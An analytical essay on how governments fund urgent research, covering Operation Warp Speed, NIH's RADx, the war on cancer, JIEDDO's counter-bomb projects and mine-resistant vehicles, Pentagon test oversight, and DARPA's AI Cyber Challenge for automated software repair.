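These commitments add up to about $11 billion. Estimates for the whole programme, including later orders and other costs, are usually about $18 billion. Half the candidates were ready by early 2021. Novavax had trouble with manufacturing, and the first version of the Sanofi vaccine produced too weak a response in older adults. AstraZeneca's vaccine protected many people in other countries but never reached American patients. Merck, which had a smaller federal grant for a fourth type of vaccine, gave up both its candidates in January 2021.

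The two fastest vaccines used mRNA, a technology that no regulator had licensed for a vaccine. The entry test for the Pentagon's urgent purchases would probably have excluded them. A funder that preferred the safest-looking type might have put all its money into protein vaccines, which had a long track record, and waited much longer for a vaccine.

A company normally waits for good trial results before building large-scale production for a vaccine. Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running. If a trial failed, the government would throw the doses away. Pfizer's arrangement was pull funding instead. The company took no American money for development, and the government agreed to buy 100 million doses only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

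Most of the time saved came from this overlap. The companies still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. In Pfizer's main trial, 170 people fell ill with COVID-19 after the second dose, of whom 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. These results were clear enough that nobody had to rely on a panel's opinion of which design was more promising.

Economists including Michael Kremer and Susan Athey had argued for spending even more on factories in advance, because delay was so costly. Suppose that a pandemic costs $100 billion a month and that a $2 billion factory, if its vaccine works, would end it one month sooner. The factory is worth building even if the vaccine has only a 3 per cent chance of working, because the average gain of $3 billion exceeds the cost. A company would not build it, since it would collect only the price of the doses, not the value of ending the pandemic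 sooner. The economists therefore wanted governments to pay for capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure.

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) estimated that the capacity to vaccinate three billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 a person. Adding capacity for another billion would be worth roughly $600 to $1,000 a person, when governments were paying between $6 and $40 for a course of vaccine. These figures depend on uncertain forecasts of the pandemic and on the value assigned to lives and lost output. But even if they were ten times too high, the extra capacity would probably still have been worth more than it cost.

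The candidates were less independent than they appear in the table. All six relied on the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. If an immune response to the spike had failed to protect people or, as some scientists feared, had made the disease worse, all six would have failed. Earlier research on related coronaviruses had made the spike a very promising target, so the planners were probably right to accept this risk. A seventh candidate with a different target would have helped more than a seventh spike vaccine, but only if it had a reasonable chance of working.

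Manufacturing created another shared risk, because the government had paid for two viral-vector vaccines but a single factory in Baltimore was making both. In early 2021, workers there let an ingredient of AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminate a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, ruining up to 15 million doses.

Gross and Sampat criticise the response to COVID-19 as too narrow. Doctors also needed treatments, ways to manage patients and better evidence on how to limit the spread, and no single body managed research on all of these as OSRD might have. They acknowledge that expertise is now spread across many more institutions than in 1940, which makes central direction harder.

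### Dropping weak projects in stages

COVID-19 testing was one of the exceptions. In April 2020, NIH launched Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx) with $1.5 billion from Congress. Its main branch for new technology spent little on each of many ideas at first, then spent large sums only on those that passed early screening.

A promising team first spent about a week with engineers, business advisers and experts on regulation, who looked for reasons its test would fail. The next stage paid for several weeks of laboratory checks and planning. Teams that passed could get money for manufacturing. Several hundred teams applied in the first few months. By the end of July 2020, about 30 had reached the laboratory stage and seven had won manufacturing awards, worth $248.7 million in all.

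NIH paid teams as they met milestones, and a team that missed them could lose the rest of its money. This rule is much stronger than the one at ARPA-E, where directors can close a project but seldom do. At RADx, a project stopped unless somebody decided to move it to the next stage, so nobody had to make the unpleasant decision to cancel it. This approach also follows Nelson's advice to run many projects while they are cheap and narrow them to a few once they become expensive.

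The programme produced useful tests quickly. One of its grantees, Ellume, won authorisation in December 2020 for the first home test that Americans could buy without a prescription. The test had passed every stage of the programme, but the following autumn Ellume had to recall about two million of them because a fault in mass production caused too many false positives.

### What the programmes started with

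All of these programmes began with existing research to build on. OSRD had the pre-war discoveries of radio waves, nuclear fission and a mould that killed bacteria. James Conant, a chemist who helped run the office, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. Warp Speed had decades of work on mRNA and years of research on the spike protein, and most RADx teams were adapting methods that already detected other infections.

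This is why each project's chance of success was high enough for the government to get a success by backing a manageable number. If each vaccine had had a 1 per cent chance, backing six would have given about a 6 per cent chance of getting at least one that worked, and the government would have needed nearly 300 to raise that to 95 per cent. When candidates are that poor, it is usually better to pay for research that improves them or produces new ones than to back more of the same quality. OSRD did some of this with fission, supporting fundamental research despite the uncertain timetable because the possible reward was so large.

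People in each programme could also tell whether an approach worked. Engineers could see whether a radar set detected an aircraft, and doctors could see whether an infection cleared. This is an unstated assumption of the formula, which gives the chance that at least one approach works. The funder still has to find out which one. Anyone proposing a Warp Speed for AI safety has to address how to do that before deciding how many projects to fund.

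### The war on cancer

Governments and historians remember these programmes partly because they worked, and could easily have overlooked many expensive failures. Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how widely developers use parallel paths, so nobody can calculate how often the method succeeds.

The American war on cancer is the best-known effort that might count as a disappointment. In January 1971, President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million and called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and put people on the moon. The National Cancer Act followed that December. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled between 1971 and 1977, before adjusting for inflation, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976.

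It did not arrive. In 1986, John Bailar and Elaine Smith argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the country was losing the war, because the death rate from cancer had risen even after they adjusted for an ageing population. Survival after diagnosis can improve without anybody living longer, so the longer survival times that defenders could cite did not settle the matter. A woman whose cancer kills her at 70 survives for three years if doctors find it at 67, and for seven if they find it at 63. Fifteen years after the act, experts still disagreed about how to measure progress.

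Part of the effort also relied heavily on the assumption that viruses cause much of human cancer. Since 1964, the institute had run a large programme of contracts to find such viruses, in the hope of making vaccines. In 1974, a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder criticised the programme because a small group of scientists controlled contracts from which they also benefited. Viruses cause some cancers, including most cervical cancer, but not most cancers in the United States. Funding dozens of virus laboratories could not make up for this, because they all relied on the same assumption. Some of their work helped other scientists discover how a cell's own genes can turn it cancerous, which proved more important than the original aim.

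Assessments of the war on cancer have become more favourable over time. The age-adjusted death rate peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Much of this is because fewer people smoke, but earlier detection and better treatment also helped, and some of the treatments came from research funded under the act. The programme may well have been worth the money as a long-term investment in science, but it failed as a crash programme with a deadline. More money in 1971 would probably not have changed that, because nobody then understood the disease well enough to produce good candidate treatments for most types of cancer.

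By the 1960s, in contrast, doctors had several drugs that each held childhood leukaemia back for a while, and they could tell within a few years whether a combination kept children alive. They tested one combination after another in trials, and most children now survive a disease that used to kill nearly all who got it.

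## Testing rushed solutions and passing them on

Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan watched how American troops protected themselves against roadside bombs and changed the bombs in response. Equipment that worked well when it arrived could be nearly useless a year later, whereas doctors who tested a leukaemia drug could expect much the same results from it the next year. The Pentagon therefore had to keep checking each piece of equipment after troops had it, and find somebody to pay for the ones worth keeping.

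Bomb incidents in Iraq rose from 22 in June 2003 to more than 600 in June 2004 and more than 2,000 in June 2006, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009). An Army task force began work in October 2003 with $20 million, mostly for training and tactics. In June 2004, the commander of US forces in the region asked for something like the Manhattan Project to find a technical solution. The task force's budget rose to $100 million that year, $1.3 billion in 2005 and $3.7 billion in 2006, when the Pentagon made it a permanent body, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO). By the end of fiscal year 2011, Congress had given JIEDDO more than $18 billion, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012).

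### How JIEDDO approved and paid for ideas

JIEDDO took urgent requests from commanders, asked companies, universities and military laboratories for ideas, and assessed what they offered. Its director could approve projects costing up to $25 million. More expensive projects went to a panel of 15 senior Pentagon managers and then to the deputy secretary of defense.

From 2007 Congress gave JIEDDO its own money, so projects did not have to wait for the Army's or Navy's budget. JIEDDO passed the funds to one of the services, which managed the contract. Troops then tried the equipment in the field. JIEDDO planned to pay the running costs for two fiscal years, after which a service would take over the project or it would end.

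JIEDDO often skipped its own approval steps. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) examined 56 of its most expensive projects, worth $4.67 billion. JIEDDO had kept 26 of them out of the approval process by calling them overhead, a word that neither its own rules nor the Pentagon's defined clearly. For example, when JIEDDO paid role players to make training exercises realistic, it treated those with speaking parts as a counter-bomb project and the silent extras as overhead. It also classed a radar as overhead after spending $67.4 million on it, so the deputy secretary never had to approve it.

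Of the 30 projects that did go through the process, 22 missed required steps. JIEDDO released money for 13 of them without first getting the outside approval they needed. It committed $28.7 million to one project, expected to cost $348 million, 25 days before the deputy secretary approved it.

Staff thought that getting equipment to troops quickly mattered more than paperwork, and a delay of 25 days could lead to deaths. But the missing records made it harder to learn from the projects. Officials could not find the files for five of the 30 projects. For another, they had no record of when it began, who proposed it or what the original idea was, and an evaluator would need these facts to judge whether it had achieved its aim.

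### Jammers, armour, detection and bomb makers

A jammer transmits radio signals that stop a bomb from receiving the command to explode. Insurgents could get around it by triggering bombs with a wire or a pressure plate instead. Some early models also interfered with American radios, and one vehicle-mounted model prompted at least 20 proposals to correct design flaws after the Pentagon had awarded the contract. In 2007 JIEDDO sent a portable jammer to Iraq, but soldiers who were already wearing body armour found it too heavy and made little use of it. A laboratory test of whether it blocked signals would not have revealed this problem.

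Armour protects people however the bomb is triggered. Insurgents responded with larger charges and bombs that fired a slug of metal through the side of a vehicle. Each new layer of armour made the vehicles heavier, and the heaviest could not use some roads and bridges.

Dogs, robots and sensors can find a bomb before it explodes, which protects everyone nearby, including civilians. But search teams can cover only some of the roads, and a bomb with very little metal is hard to find with a metal detector.

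JIEDDO also paid for attacks on the networks that built and planted the bombs. Since 2003, an Army-led cell in Iraq had been collecting fingerprints and bomb parts from bombings to identify individual makers. Catching one skilled maker might prevent dozens of explosions, but someone else might take over the work, and nobody can count the bombs the captured maker would have built.

Backing several remedies at once made sense, as long as somebody compared them. JIEDDO tried at least three databases for tracking the Pentagon's counter-bomb projects and abandoned each one. Without a full list, the services could easily pay for similar work. GAO found six systems that used beams of energy to disable bombs, costing a total of about $104 million. The services had not worked together on them, so some may have duplicated others.

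### What JIEDDO could show for the money

JIEDDO tracked how quickly it answered requests and how many of its projects it had assessed, but these figures didn't measure its effect on the bombings. The Pentagon never turned JIEDDO's mission, to defeat the bombs as "weapons of strategic influence", into a measurable goal. GAO reviewed 17 planning efforts and related events from 2006 to 2011 and found that all of them were inadequate or had been dropped. A new plan in January 2012 had 230 measures. GAO thought it promising but had no time to evaluate it.

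JIEDDO officials told GAO that they could not establish a statistical link between their projects and the trend in attacks. Establishing one was hard, but they also passed up evidence. At a general's request, a research institute compared bomb incidents in Iraq before and after one project meant to reduce them. Incidents had increased in the areas where troops used it. Officials said JIEDDO did not analyse the data because the data would not demonstrate effectiveness. The increase does not prove that the project failed, since commanders may have used it where violence was already rising. But analysing the data might have shown officials how to fix the project, or that they should stop paying for it.

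JIEDDO seems to have improved later. Its own assessments as of August 2014, cited in GAO's follow-up, showed better results from its projects and faster deployment in 2010–2012 than in 2007–2009. By that August, the Pentagon was planning to make it much smaller (Lopez, *Counter-IED Organization to Continue at Smaller Size*, 2014). In 2016 it became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (GAO, *Improvised Threats*, 2018).

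### Mine-resistant vehicles and the lives they saved

Field commanders in Iraq had asked for mine-resistant vehicles as early as 2004, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math*. The Pentagon didn't act on a large scale until 2007, but then it moved fast. Between February 2007 and October 2009, it delivered more than 16,000 of the vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Emerging Capabilities* (Winn, Miles and Seraphin, 2024).

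Vehicles such as the South African Casspir already had blast-deflecting hulls. The first requirement was only a few pages long and mostly specified a vehicle that could survive a blast from below and drive on steep slopes without tipping over. Nine companies received contracts to supply at least four vehicles each for evaluation, and the Pentagon placed large orders with those whose vehicles did well. Congress let officials spend the money on research, purchases or upkeep as needed.

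The programme also learned from attacks in a way that JIEDDO often did not. A team studied every bomb blast in the war zone and sent its findings to the engineers. Troops reported faults to the programme office daily, and manufacturers often put an improved version into production overnight.

The Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 vehicles for $45 billion. In 2011 the military estimated that they had saved as many as 40,000 lives. About 6,500 American troops had died in the two wars by mid-2012, so the estimate implied that the death toll would have been about seven times as high without the vehicles. A senior defence official later admitted that the figure was too high, according to *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. The military seems to have assumed that everyone in an attacked vehicle would otherwise have died.

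The Pentagon later said the vehicles had saved a minimum of just over 2,000 lives. If that was the true number, each life saved cost about $22 million, although this ignores the injuries the vehicles prevented.

The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan asked whether cheaper armour would have done as well. Their paper, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), uses military records on 424 Army units over 71 months. The public version disguises the country and the vehicles, but their earlier slides, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2010), name Iraq and call the vehicles light, medium and heavy. The heavy vehicles include the mine-resistant type.

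| Vehicle | Purchase price | Cost of three years in Iraq | Estimated effect on infantry deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $50,000 | $143,000 | Baseline |
| Medium | $170,000 | $345,000 | Fewer than with light vehicles |
| Heavy | $600,000 | $780,000 | Little different from medium |

Rohlfs and Sullivan estimated how a unit's monthly deaths depended on its mix of vehicles. In simplified form, their equation is:

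deaths = a₁ × all vehicles + (a₂ − a₁) × medium vehicles + (a₃ − a₁) × heavy vehicles + other factors

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the changes in monthly deaths that come with one more light, medium or heavy vehicle. Replacing a light vehicle with a medium one adds one medium vehicle and removes one light one, so its effect is a₂ − a₁. Likewise, the effect of replacing a medium vehicle with a heavy one is a₃ − a₂. The other factors include the number of troops, the unit, the province and the month. In the most careful versions, the study in effect compares units that were in the same province in the same month but had different vehicles.

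For infantry, medium vehicles were a good purchase. In an essay quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, the two economists wrote that one life was saved for every seven medium vehicles, at a cost of $1 million to $2 million per life. The study's full range of estimates is much wider, from $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life. Economists often consider a safety measure worthwhile if it costs less than about $7.5 million per life saved.

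A heavy vehicle cost $435,000 more than a medium one over three years. To meet the same standard, the Army would have had to save one extra life for every 17 heavy vehicles it used. Rohlfs and Sullivan found no appreciable reduction in deaths.

The economists acknowledge that most of the heavy vehicles arrived after the worst of the fighting, when there were fewer deaths to prevent and any effect was harder to detect. They also found weak evidence that the vehicles would have been worth the cost in a more violent period. The infantry sample was small, with only three or four units in some months, and the economists had to estimate how many vehicles each unit had from the roughly one-third that the Army tracked. Their study is good evidence against the Pentagon's largest claims, but it does not show that the extra armour was useless.

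### Why the effect is hard to measure

The vehicles' supporters objected strongly. Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, said survival was 14 times better than in Humvees, according to Breaking Defense (2012). This presumably means an attack was one-fourteenth as likely to kill. James Hasik, a defence industry analyst, said in *The MRAP* that the economists' data were faulty. Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps official, thought the economists should have examined casualties attack by attack.

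Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, agree that soldiers are safer in a heavy vehicle if it hits a bomb. But they argue that deaths per attack are the wrong measure, because a new vehicle can change when, where and how attacks happen.

Suppose that 100 bomb attacks on medium vehicles would kill ten soldiers, and that heavy vehicles would halve the deaths per attack. Insurgents respond by directing 30 of the 100 attacks at foot patrols, and those 30 kill six soldiers. The other 70 attacks, still aimed at vehicles, kill about 3.5. Total deaths fall only from 10 to 9.5, even though the heavy vehicles are twice as safe.

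The economists have some evidence that troops changed their behaviour. When armoured and cavalry units received the new vehicles, they used tanks and similar vehicles less, and their deaths increased. Soldiers also reportedly avoided some dirt roads and bridges because the new vehicles were so heavy. However, the economists have no direct evidence that insurgents switched to attacking foot patrols, so nobody knows how much any such switch reduced the vehicles' benefit.

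Counting all of a unit's deaths causes other problems. If commanders sent the heavy vehicles down the most dangerous roads in a province, the units that had them would suffer more deaths, and the vehicles would look less effective than they were. If insurgents instead attacked neighbouring units that had lighter armour, the heavy vehicles would look more effective than they were. Adjusting for province and month does not remove either error.

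The trend for the whole country is even less useful. Casualties began to fall before many of the heavy vehicles arrived. In the preceding months, the United States had sent tens of thousands more troops, and tactics and local politics were changing too. Gayl also pointed out that some heavy vehicles were in Iraq before the Army's figures recorded any. Rohlfs and Sullivan accept this, but think the missing vehicles were too few to matter.

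Delivering the vehicles took about a year and a half, so some units had to wait anyway. If the Army had chosen at random which of several similar units got them first, later differences in deaths between those units would have been much better evidence of whether the vehicles saved lives. Commanders would have had good reason to supply the units in most danger first, but they could have drawn lots among the rest. The results might still have held only until insurgents built a different kind of bomb.

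### Sending equipment with known faults

When people are dying for lack of protection, it can be right to deploy something that has failed part of its test. Section 3601 of the U.S. Code, which covers urgent purchases, allows for this. The Pentagon must assess how well the equipment performs in realistic use, under procedures set by its director of testing. Whoever decides on deployment must be told of any way the equipment falls short of the original request. But the law bars the Pentagon's process from requiring that a fault decide the matter.

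Officials can still refuse to deploy equipment because of a fault, but no rule may require them to refuse. They cannot waive the assessment.

This is a sensible rule for something like a mine-resistant vehicle. A truck that handles badly on rough ground may still be much safer than the one soldiers use now. The rule is riskier when the fault affects the equipment's main purpose. Troops who trust a jammer that does not work may drive down a road they would otherwise have avoided, and be worse off than without one.

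The law also gives the testing director access to records from the field, so that testers can finish their work after deployment. JIEDDO's experience suggests that those records may be poor. Its officials told GAO that rushed projects often had no good plan for collecting data and that soldiers in combat had more urgent things to do. A funder could reduce this problem before deployment by building a simple recorder into the equipment or paying for analysts to go with it.

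A fast programme can also include realistic tests. The Pentagon's Rapid Reaction Technology Office aims to finish some prototypes within 6 to 18 months. Since 2003, it has sponsored tests of more than 300 systems at a range in Yuma, Arizona. Developers used the results to improve their prototypes, and buyers used them to plan later purchases.

### Fewer testers for faster programmes

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation sets the rules for these assessments and gives an independent view of whether new weapons work. It has lost most of its staff. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts from 126 civilian posts to 30 and an end to contractor support within seven days. The number of posts had recovered to 45 by September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which describes a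 June 2026 GAO report.

In fiscal year 2024, the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the five-year Middle Tier pathway. By February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active Middle Tier efforts. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid tests that the law requires for ordinary weapons. The services may still test the other 95 or so efforts themselves, but those testers belong to the organisation that wants the weapon.

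The whole list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. That drop overstates the loss of oversight, because some programmes had finished testing and others had ended or merged. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught. The office had also built up new units for cyber and space. But the remaining staff were covering more programmes, often outside their fields, and reported a particular shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, the field that includes jammers.

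The Secretary defended his wider reforms by saying that the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". It would accept more failed purchases so that troops would not have to wait for equipment. This can be a good trade, as it was with the mine-resistant vehicles, but officials need test results to know whether they are making that trade. If a weapon's faults go unnoticed until troops use it, the Pentagon has endangered the troops when it meant to risk only money.

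### Who pays after the prototype

JIEDDO paid a device's running costs for less time than the Pentagon's normal budget cycle takes, so a military service that waited to see how the device performed would be too late to have its regular budget cover those costs when JIEDDO stopped paying. The service could cover the gap with special war funding, but Congress did not necessarily renew that each year.

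Most projects ended up on this temporary money. For fiscal year 2010, JIEDDO recommended that the services use war funding to continue 19 projects worth $233 million. It recommended only three projects for the services' permanent budgets. These were worth $4.5 million, less than 2 per cent of the value of all the projects it wanted to hand over. Two provided bomb-sniffing dogs and the third detected homemade explosives.

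The following year, the Army and Navy rejected or postponed 16 projects that JIEDDO wanted them to take. JIEDDO then had to shut them down or keep paying for them, which left less money for new ideas. Some would have required the service to give up something it valued more, and others were projects it had never wanted. GAO describes three training projects, including a $19.1 million site for practising searches, that JIEDDO approved without consulting the Army's counter-bomb office. The Army turned down all three, two of them because it was already doing something similar.

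A portable jammer was a harder case. The regional command wanted a new model for troops in combat, but the Army and Marine Corps had no formal requirement for it, and in 2009 nobody had settled who would pay. The Pentagon complained that GAO gave too much weight to the services' preferences and too little to the urgent needs of commanders. It had a point, because a service planning for the next 20 years may reasonably reject equipment that would save lives now. Even so, someone has to pay for batteries and train each new unit that uses the equipment.

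Refusing a handover can also be the right decision. Some devices were useful only against a kind of bomb that insurgents had stopped making. If the Pentagon counted every project without a permanent buyer as a failure, officials would have a reason to keep equipment that troops no longer needed.

### Six attributes of successful adoption

Winn and colleagues tried to work out what allows a new technology to reach troops quickly. They interviewed officials and technical experts and studied two cases, the mine-resistant vehicles and a very large bomb that an Air Force laboratory developed around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They propose six attributes:

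- Senior leaders support the project and can move money and people to it.
- Few laws or policies stand in its way.
- Steady funding is available, preferably for any stage of the work.
- The technology is mature.
- Manufacturers can make it in the quantity needed.
- Troops can use it without much new training or a new supply system.

The list is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Both cases succeeded in getting equipment out quickly, so they cannot show how many failed projects had the same attributes. The researchers work for an institute run by a defence industry association, whose members would benefit from faster purchases. They also credit the mine-resistant vehicles with a dramatic reduction in casualties, a claim that Rohlfs and Sullivan dispute.

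JIEDDO had the first three attributes: it reported directly to the deputy secretary, could skip much of the normal process and had billions of dollars of its own. It still struggled to hand over its projects or show that they worked. High-level support and flexible money can get equipment to troops, but they do not give anyone a reason to keep paying for it.

Winn and colleagues also propose a new pathway for prototypes that no commander has asked for. Troops would try a small number and say whether they were useful before the military bought more. This could reveal good ideas that the requirements system misses. The proposal would accept technology at readiness level 4, the laboratory-bench stage, which fits poorly with the researchers' own advice to choose mature technology. It also relies heavily on the judgement of troops, who could soon tell a developer that a jammer was too heavy but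 could not tell from one deployment whether it had reduced deaths.

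## Fast funding for software defences

The Pentagon needed 32 months to deliver about 16,000 mine-resistant vehicles. A software developer can make 16,000 copies of a program for almost nothing and send them out the same afternoon. A small team can often release a first version within weeks, read users' complaints the next day and later correct a fault in every copy. This makes it more reasonable to release an imperfect program, and less wasteful to drop it if nobody finds it useful. But somebody must still install each copy and check that it works with everything else on the machine, which can take much longer than writing the program.

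### The software acquisition pathway

The US military has had a separate purchasing route for software since 2020. It covers both software that runs on ordinary computers and software built into weapons. To use it, a sponsor needs written approval from the official in charge and a draft of a short statement of users' needs, which replaces the usual long requirement. Before development begins, the programme needs a cost estimate, a strategy, and an agreement in which the users' organisation promises to provide people to try the software and comment on it.

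Within a year of first committing money to development, the programme must show that its software works in actual use. It must then deliver new capabilities at least once a year. These deadlines are much stricter than the Middle Tier's five years, and they suit a team that can build something small and useful first. The law behind the pathway calls for proven technologies, so Congress did not intend it for open-ended research. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made the pathway the preferred route for all the department's software development.

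GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) compared the military's purchasing policies with the practice of leading companies, which design, test and release products in repeated cycles and use customers' feedback from each cycle in the next. Of the four pathways for weapons, only the software pathway had Army, Navy and Air Force policies that fully included such cycles. For example, the Air Force and Navy policies for urgent purchases explained how to refine a requirement but not how to use feedback from troops.

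GAO assessed the content of the policies. It interviewed officials from nine programmes but did not measure whether programmes on the software pathway delivered sooner. Some officials doubted that repeated cycles were feasible for their programme. The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle used the software pathway for its code and the Middle Tier for its hardware, and officials said this helped it get through major decisions faster.

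Users quickly complain that a program is slow or confusing, but they rarely notice a security flaw until somebody exploits it. A funder that wants better defences therefore needs more than user feedback to find out whether they work.

### A contest with hidden flaws

DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research. Teams had to build systems that would find and repair flaws in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) without human help. Forty-two teams entered. The best seven in the August 2024 semifinal each won $2 million and a place in the final, according to DARPA (2024). The prize money rewarded past results but also helped to pay for another year of work, so a small company did not have to finance the whole attempt itself.

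Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. Several of them were on the winning team and others were organisers, but they had the contest's complete records. The scored round lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The organisers set 48 scored challenges based on 24 real programs, in which they had planted 63 flaws. Most were new flaws inspired by old ones, so that a model could not repeat an answer from its training data. Some challenges covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. The systems also had to judge whether 13 warnings from conventional code-checking tools were correct, and five were false alarms.

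| Submission | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A repair that removes the flaw and leaves the program working |
| Verdict on a warning | 0.5 to 1 | Saying correctly whether the flaw is real |
| Bundle | −7 to +7 | Linking the submissions that concern the same flaw |

The weights reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save, or waste if it were wrong. Points for a proof, patch or verdict fell by up to half as the deadline approached. The organisers also reduced a system's score on each challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. If r is the share that were correct, the published penalties fit a multiplier of:

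1 − (1 − r)^4

Teams could therefore submit a few guesses with little penalty, but a large number would lose them points. A system that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 50 per cent of the time lost 6 per cent of its points, and one that was right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent.

Scoring rules like these can go badly wrong. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes one competitor's simulation of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a DARPA contest that ended in 2016, which suggested that an entry that did nothing would have come third. This time the organisers corrected the rules as they went. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could count, which penalised systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each patch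 against the proofs from every team. They also held three unscored practice rounds beforehand, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system.

DARPA could run this as a contest because the organisers had a way to test for success. They knew where each planted flaw was and could check a claimed proof by running it. They did not need to know how a good system would work, and the finalists' designs differed greatly. The winners combined many methods, while one small team had AI write over 90 per cent of its code. The organisers also knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate a success rate. The systems found real flaws too, but nobody can calculate a success rate for those because the number they missed is unknown.

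### What the systems achieved

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems repaired 80 per cent of the flaws they found. DARPA gives this figure as 68 per cent, but that is the share of all 63 flaws.

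DARPA also counted 18 real flaws, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12.

No single system did as well as all seven together. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues, with the numbers of correct submissions calculated from their accuracy rates.

| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Computing and model costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
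| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

The scores are a poor guide to which methods were best. The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved nearly as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied fairly basic techniques would have finished in the top three. To learn which ideas to develop further, a funder would have needed to test them separately.

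The test was also better at checking discoveries than repairs. Running an input shows whether it crashes the program, but a patch can stop the crash and still be wrong. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding tools the planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them. Experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check, and rejected 38 per cent from one tool and 46 per cent from the other. One patch left the wrong colours at the edges of images. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting its cause. The top two finalists did better, but about a fifth of their patches were wrong.

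### The $152 repair

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle as a task, so this figure is not the average cost of a repair. The presentation puts total spending on computing and models at $359,000, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. However, Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. DARPA may have counted duplicates as successes, since one system sent more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

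Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that at least one system repaired gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates the cost per flaw for a single system, because seven systems worked on the same flaws. Trail of Bits spent about $2,100 per correct patch. These figures exclude engineers' salaries and prizes, but even a few thousand dollars is cheap for repairing a serious flaw in widely used software.

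### After the prizes

The top three teams shared $8.5 million, and all seven released their systems for anyone to use. More than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud service, which the organisers had since shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not examine a new program without that service.

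Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, built a common platform that runs on a single machine. They adapted the winning system to it and then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight programs, three of them serious. They have an interest in stressing the need for such a platform, and even they report that four of the seven teams had already published a version of their system, or a guide, for running it locally. Still, the techniques clearly worked, and the main obstacle was that nobody had packaged them for ordinary developers.

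The budget helps explain why the handover problem recurred here. DARPA and ARPA-H awarded $22.5 million in semifinal and final prizes, and offered another $1.4 million for putting the technology into real software. A software contest could hold back a larger share of its money until outsiders have used the winning systems for several months.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a programme called Patch the Planet, saying that by 2026 AI models were finding flaws faster than people could repair them. Security engineers check what the models find before passing it on, then help the software's maintainers write repairs. Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, helped found the programme.

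On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. The European Union's emergency response team, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, said attackers could use either flaw to run their own code on a server without a password. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a warning the same day.

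PHP's developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024. They did not consider it a concern at first, and could not decide on a fix that would keep other software working. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

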